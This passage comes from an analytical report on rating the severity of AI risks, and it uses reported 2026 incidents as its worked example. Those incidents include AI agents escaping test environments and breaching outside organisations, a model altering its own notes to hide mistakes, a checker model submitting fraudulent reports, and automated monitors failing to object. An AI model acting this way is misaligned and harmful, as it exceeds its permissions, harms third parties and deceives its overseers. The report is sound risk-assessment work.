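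Another problem is that the steps in an AI risk scenario tend to become easier together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a new system is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of completing each step, or strong, with a 90% chance. The average for each step is 50%, so a modeller who treats the steps as independent gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The correct figure is

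$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^3) \approx 36.5\%$$

which is almost three times as high. Most current models make this assumption of independence, according to Jackson and colleagues. Correcting it takes a lot of data, because a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45.

Estimates also go out of date, because the attackers, defences and AI systems they describe can all change within months. Workshop participants generally wanted modellers to update their estimates after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates.

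Some modellers use AI systems in place of scarce human experts to help estimate the danger of similar systems. This is cheap, and the answers can resemble those of people, but any blind spot the systems share could affect both the danger and the estimate.

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models for each risk. If models with different structures all estimate that one safeguard reduces harm more than another, a company can act on that ranking even when the models' estimates of total harm differ widely. The agreement is weaker evidence if all the models omit the same scenario.

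Scenarios left out of risk models are a particular problem for the harm thresholds in laws and company frameworks. Workshop participants thought that, because of these omissions, many current methods might give only a lower limit on risk. A lower limit can show that a system exceeds a threshold, but not that it is safely below one, which a developer needs to know before releasing it.

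## Applying the three criteria to a rare AI failure

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with its own access to programs and the internet. In 2026, developers disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had acted on other people's computer systems without authorisation. Most outcomes so far have been mild, but many researchers think far worse ones are possible, so the severity rating depends heavily on which criterion is used.

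The hazard is an agent that can access and operate external systems, and the event is one or more agents doing so without authorisation. The outcome could be anything from a copied file to a failed power grid.

### The cases disclosed in 2026

| Disclosed | By | Whose agents | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Limited private data taken; some private test data made public; accounts on other services used |
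| 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic | Three organisations breached; malicious software ran on 15 systems |
| By 10 September | Anthropic | Anthropic | Outside systems accessed in a fourth case |
| By 16 September | A press report, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Unauthorised text written to several websites |
| By 26 September | OpenAI | OpenAI | Some data on US government websites accessed |
| By 16 October | OpenAI | OpenAI | 24 years of hospital bed data downloaded; a payment made from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet; an organisation's internal systems changed |
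| By 16 November | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs | Attempts to reach confidential data through Epoch AI's website |
| November | WorkOS | A security researcher | Customers' contact details and records of sales and support conversations taken |

OpenAI (2026) called its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, unprecedented, but the harm was smaller than that word suggests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data and that the attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The agents also compromised an account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026).

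Simmons reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (2026) that Anthropic blamed its July cases on failures in the test environment. The figure of 15 affected systems comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Muncaster covers the fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026), and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) covers the government websites.

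*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the October cases. OpenAI marked two of them "critical", including the download of hospital bed data, although the reported harm was small. The label seems to reflect how the agent behaved more than the harm it caused, so an assessor can't use it as a severity rating.

An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during a test by an outside company, Irregular. OpenAI says Irregular has found no impact beyond that site's data, but is still investigating.

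### Which cases belong in the record?

The failures in the last two rows of the table differ somewhat. Trajectory Labs, a research company, says its agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, the research organisation whose website the agents probed, could not confirm the model. In the WorkOS case, an AI tool got out of its test environment while a security researcher was testing it. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the tool took a significant amount of customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company, and that the researcher says he later deleted the data.

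An assessor who counts all AI agents, not only developers' agents, would include WorkOS, possibly the largest loss of customer data in the table. A still broader class would cover agents that damage systems they are allowed to use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, records developers' complaints that a model deleted their files and whole databases.

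Other cases on the developers' own lists fit none of these classes. Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, but in some of them a model altered its own notes to hide mistakes, which affected no outside system.

### Rating by the record and by the most probable outcome

The six-level scale from Wisakanto and colleagues suits this comparison because it separates disasters that many scales group together. Its lowest level starts at one death or $10 million in damage.

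The reported harm consists of lost data, misused accounts and disrupted systems, so the historical rating depends on cost. If each case had cost its victims less than $10 million, for example, the worst, typical and average past cases would all fall below the scale's lowest level, and the choice between them would not affect the rating.

That result could change if the developer's own losses count. OpenAI delayed the training of its most advanced models after the Hugging Face attack. The worst past case would be level 1 if the delay cost more than $10 million, and level 2 if it cost more than $200 million. The assessor has to decide whether the harm includes a company's spending on precautions after an incident.

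The most probable outcome is also below the scale, since most known cases ended with someone's data being read or copied. An assessor using the ARMS method would instead ask which accident would have been most likely if the event had escalated. At Hugging Face, that might have been a larger leak of private data or a long outage. As an illustration, either could cost tens of millions of dollars, which would be level 1.

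### Rating by the worst credible outcome

No past case shows how likely a disaster is, so this rating needs assumed numbers. All the losses, deaths, probabilities and rates in the next table are illustrative. They are based on an assumed ten events a year, which is close to the number of developers' cases disclosed in 2026.

| Outcome | Level | Probability, given the event | Exceedance rate, per year |
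|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under $10 million | Below 1 | 0.98889 | (all events) 10 |
| $50 million loss | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 9 |
| $1 billion loss | 2 | 0.001 | 1 in 90 |
| $10 billion loss | 3 | 0.0001 | about 1 in 900 |
| 50,000 deaths | 4 | 0.00001 | 1 in 10,000 |

The probability in the bottom row could come from three steps. Suppose one event in 100 affects a system that lives depend on, such as a power grid, one in 50 of those events does serious damage, and one in 20 of the damaging ones spreads widely enough to kill 50,000 people. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 100,000.

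The worst credible outcome is a $50 million loss if "credible" means at least a 1 in 30 chance per year, and 50,000 deaths if it means at least a 1 in 20,000 chance per year.

| Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|
| Historical record: worst, typical or average case | Below 1 |
| Most probable outcome | Below 1 |
| Most probable outcome of level 1 or higher | 1 |
| Worst credible, strict floor | 1 |
| Worst credible, loose floor | 4 |

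The highest rating depends on the estimated chance of 50,000 deaths, which is the least reliable number. If that chance were ten times lower, the outcome would occur once in 100,000 years, which is below the loose floor, and the rating would fall to level 3. Nobody could detect such an error from experience. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 events without such a disaster, or 30,000 years at ten events a year, to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 events end this way.

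A team that uses level 4 should pair it with the rate of that outcome, once in 10,000 years, rather than the event rate of ten a year.

Rating severity by the average loss would not solve the problem either, because it would put this event below level 1, the bottom of the scale, even if the assessor knew every probability exactly. If each death counts as $10 million, the ratio at most levels of the scale, the average loss is about $7.5 million. Two-thirds of that comes from the outcome with 50,000 deaths.

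### A system that keeps changing

Past cases are a guide to future ones only if the system stays much the same. The worst case on OpenAI's record is the Hugging Face attack. The company has since deactivated the research model that was mainly responsible, and it now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

These changes should make a repeat less likely at OpenAI, but more capable models could make the outcomes worse. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The absence of a disaster in the 2026 cases is weaker evidence about later models than about the models of 2026.

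A clean record quickly loses value as evidence of safety when the chance of harm is rising. Suppose ten events happen each month, and the chance that an event ends in serious harm doubles every six months. After two years without serious harm, there have been 240 events. If the chance had been constant, the 95% upper limit on it would be 1.25%. But because the chance was lower for most of that time, the 240 events provide only as much evidence as about 86 events at today's level, and the upper limit on today's chance is about 3.5%.

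A longer record barely helps. With the same growth, even an endless clean record would be worth only about 92 current events, because each earlier month counts for less than the one after it. The sum is

$$10 \times \left(1 + 2^{-1/6} + 2^{-2/6} + \dots\right) \approx 92$$

so the upper limit can never fall below about 3.3%.

The most probable rating might not change at all, because most events could keep ending mildly while the chance of a disaster grew.

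### What counts as one exposure?

Airlines divide accidents by flight hours. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and could divide incidents by models, agents, tasks or hours of use.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. An assessor could count this as one failure in one evaluation or as 700 failures among 1,200 agents. The second count gives a failure rate of about 58%, which would be an absurd estimate for ordinary use.

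The tasks also differed in difficulty. OpenAI was testing its models on 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. If the danger arises mainly when agents work on tasks they can't solve, an average rate per task will be too high for easy work and too low for hard work, as with the aircraft fault that caused accidents only in fog.

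Even with an agreed unit, outsiders would need to know the total exposure to calculate a rate. For illustration, ten incidents would be a rate of 1 in 100,000 if there had been a million agent runs, but 1 in 100 million if there had been a billion. OpenAI warned that its reports don't show how often its models misbehave (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

An assessor can list the outcomes of past events without a unit of exposure, but has to forecast the number of events per year to apply a credibility floor stated per year. If the number of events in the illustration rose from 10 to 100 a year because companies used more agents, the worst credible outcome under the strict floor would rise from level 1 to level 2, even if each event were no more dangerous.

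### Late and missing reports

The list of known cases grew for months after the events. Three of the four cases OpenAI disclosed in mid-October had happened in June, but the company didn't learn of them until August or September. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that in late September the company still described its review as "extensive and ongoing". An assessor who finished in August would have missed at least half the rows in the table.

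Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

Companies also differ about what to report, and they change their minds. After a press report revealed that its agents had written to outside websites, OpenAI said it had treated such behaviour largely as a research question. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes the statement, in which OpenAI also says it is past time to define disclosure standards. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had instead handled the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security breach, because it compromised both companies' security.

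OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets voluntary standards. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It also doesn't promise to publish every case. If severe cases tend to be complex, they will enter the historical record last, and it will look milder than it should at any given time.

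Near misses were also missing from the record. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. One internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Outside investigators can fill such gaps only for the period they examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look at the events of 7–13 July.

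Public databases are broader but hard to use for severity ratings. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report that the AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Their examples of local harms include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of personal data. A database this varied can show that a kind of harm has occurred, but the average severity of its cases would be a poor guide to the severity of harm from agents that break into computer systems.

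The OECD's monitor separates *incidents*, which have caused harm, from *hazards*, which plausibly could. In the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), the severity field contains only "AI hazard". An assessor can infer from this that the harm hasn't happened yet, but not how bad it would be. The monitor generates its explanations with AI, and the OECD warns users not to treat them as its official view.

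### Many copies of one model

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and a flaw in one copy is usually present in all of them. At Hugging Face, the agents also shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery helped the others.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of attacking an outside system. If the copies fail independently, the company can expect an attack by a single copy about every ten years. If they all fail together, it can expect an attack by all 1,000 at once about every 10,000 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the worst outcome is much worse when the copies fail together.

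Over ten years, a company whose AI agents fail independently has about a 37% chance of a clean record, while one whose agents all fail together has a 99.9% chance. An assessor who rated both companies by their past cases would probably give the second a lower severity rating, even though it is more dangerous because its agents could all attack at once.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The computers had little in common apart from the update, and no one could have predicted the failure from how often each had crashed before.

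Safeguards can have the same flaw as the models they check. Developers use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and in the hospital data case the automated checker did not consistently object to the agent's actions. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a checker tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own. An assessor therefore shouldn't count a checker as an independent barrier if it and the agent had similar training.

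Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher quoted by Forlini, suggests that automated checkers may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. This shared cause would make every copy of the resulting model more likely to cheat.

### Historical analogues

With so short a record, an assessor might look for similar disasters that did not involve AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, matches six kinds of AI risk with historical events:

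| AI risk | Historical event | Harm | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 people killed, 17 others infected | The attacker needed expert skill and a well-equipped laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Stuxnet, 2010 | About 1,000 Iranian centrifuges damaged and taken out of use | People built it for a chosen target |
| Sudden loss of control | Military coup in Chile, 1973 | Thousands reportedly killed, tens of thousands tortured | People carried it out, with an army |
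| Gradual loss of control | Flash Crash, US stock market, 2010 | Almost $1 trillion in market value briefly lost | Prices recovered in less than half an hour |
| Environmental damage | Destruction of ozone by industrial chemicals | More skin cancer | Scientists identified the cause, and governments agreed to phase it out |
| International conflict | The Cold War | Wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan | The rivalry was mainly about ideology |

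Chin uses these events to help readers picture possible routes to harm, and assigns no probabilities or severities. Severity ratings based on them would vary widely, depending largely on which event was chosen. The anthrax letters are level 1 on the scale used above, and the Chilean coup is level 3 if it killed more than 700 people. The Flash Crash is level 4 if the temporary fall in share prices counts as damage, and below the scale if only lasting harm counts.

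Chin defines a catastrophe as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. The anthrax letters, Stuxnet, the coup and the Flash Crash all fall well short of several million deaths. They show how a disaster might begin, but not that it would reach that size.

Self-spreading computer programs are a closer match for agents that act on outside systems. In 1988, the graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself far more often than he intended and disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2017, the NotPetya attack, which was aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did roughly $10 billion in damage, which is level 3. Both cases show that a program can do much more harm than its target or its author's plan would suggest, because many computers share the same weakness.

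But both were fixed programs, which could not respond once defenders had worked out how to block them. AI agents may change their approach. When researchers redirected Trajectory Labs' agents to a copy of Epoch AI's website, some agents recognised the copy and found their way back to the real one, according to AndreyEx. Human attackers also adapt, but they can't be copied a thousand times as an agent can. An assessor could use NotPetya as evidence that a computer attack can reach level 3, but not as an upper limit for agents or as a measure of how often they would cause similar damage.

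### Does the lack of a precedent matter?

Even with better data, assessors would disagree about which outcomes are credible. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, while Anthropic attributed its own cases to faulty test environments. California's law sets no minimum probability. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe.

Researchers who worry about the worst outcomes argue that a lack of precedent is not evidence of safety. Grey and Segerie make this argument most strongly for existential risks, since humanity could never recover from such an event and learn from it.

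The 2026 cases add to this argument. No agent has caused a disaster, but agents have escaped test environments, broken into other companies' systems and worked together without permission, and at least one automated checker has failed to object consistently. Each of these could be a step towards something worse. They happened despite developers' efforts to prevent them, and developers sometimes took months to notice. Anyone who judged such steps not credible in 2025 would have been wrong within a year.

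Critics reply that showing a step is possible doesn't show how probable it is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, considered three ways to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI. Forecasters can count similar past cases, but no past cases are similar enough. They can calculate from an established theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't present as a measured risk.

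Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can show skill at such forecasts. The usual scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the result. Someone who gives a disaster a 1% chance each year loses 0.0001 points in a year without one, and someone who says 0.01% loses 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although one estimate is 100 times the other. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study the danger.

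Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and "experts feel that the chance is 10%" gives them little to examine. They wrote about extinction, but the objection also applies to the level 4 rating above, which depends on three made-up probabilities. A regulator who ordered a company to stop work because of that rating could not show the company where the numbers came from.

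Those who favour precaution answer that doing nothing relies on an estimate too. A government that ignores the danger is acting as if its probability were very low, and it can't support that estimate any better than others can support a higher one. Even when estimates vary widely, a single high one can be enough to keep the average high. People may also have reasons to give low estimates, just as they may for high ones, and especially if they work for a company that wants to release a product.

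Critics can accept that arithmetic and still object to how people use it, because the average depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic estimate, which gives the most alarmed person the most influence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether the danger turned out to be large or negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making society more resilient to AI failures and collecting better evidence about them. They warn that restricting AI to a few companies could be dangerous because it would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

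One objection to relying on resilience is that it helps only if people can still repair the damage. Stronger hospitals and backup power would reduce the deaths from an attack on a power grid, and they would be worth having anyway, but they would do little if people permanently lost control of the systems they depend on.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. Hugging Face's own security staff detected and stopped the intrusion, so ordinary defences worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the slow spread of AI through the economy to give people time to respond. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack, so a policy that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

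The lack of a precedent is weak evidence that a failure will not cause serious harm. If ten events have passed without serious harm, such events are unlikely to usually end badly, since the 95% upper limit on the chance of serious harm is about 26%. But ten events provide almost no evidence about an outcome with a chance of 1 in 100,000.

The critics' case is strongest against expensive measures that make sense only if the estimate is roughly right. It is much weaker against isolating tests from the internet or reporting incidents promptly, because the known cases justify both without any estimate of a disaster.
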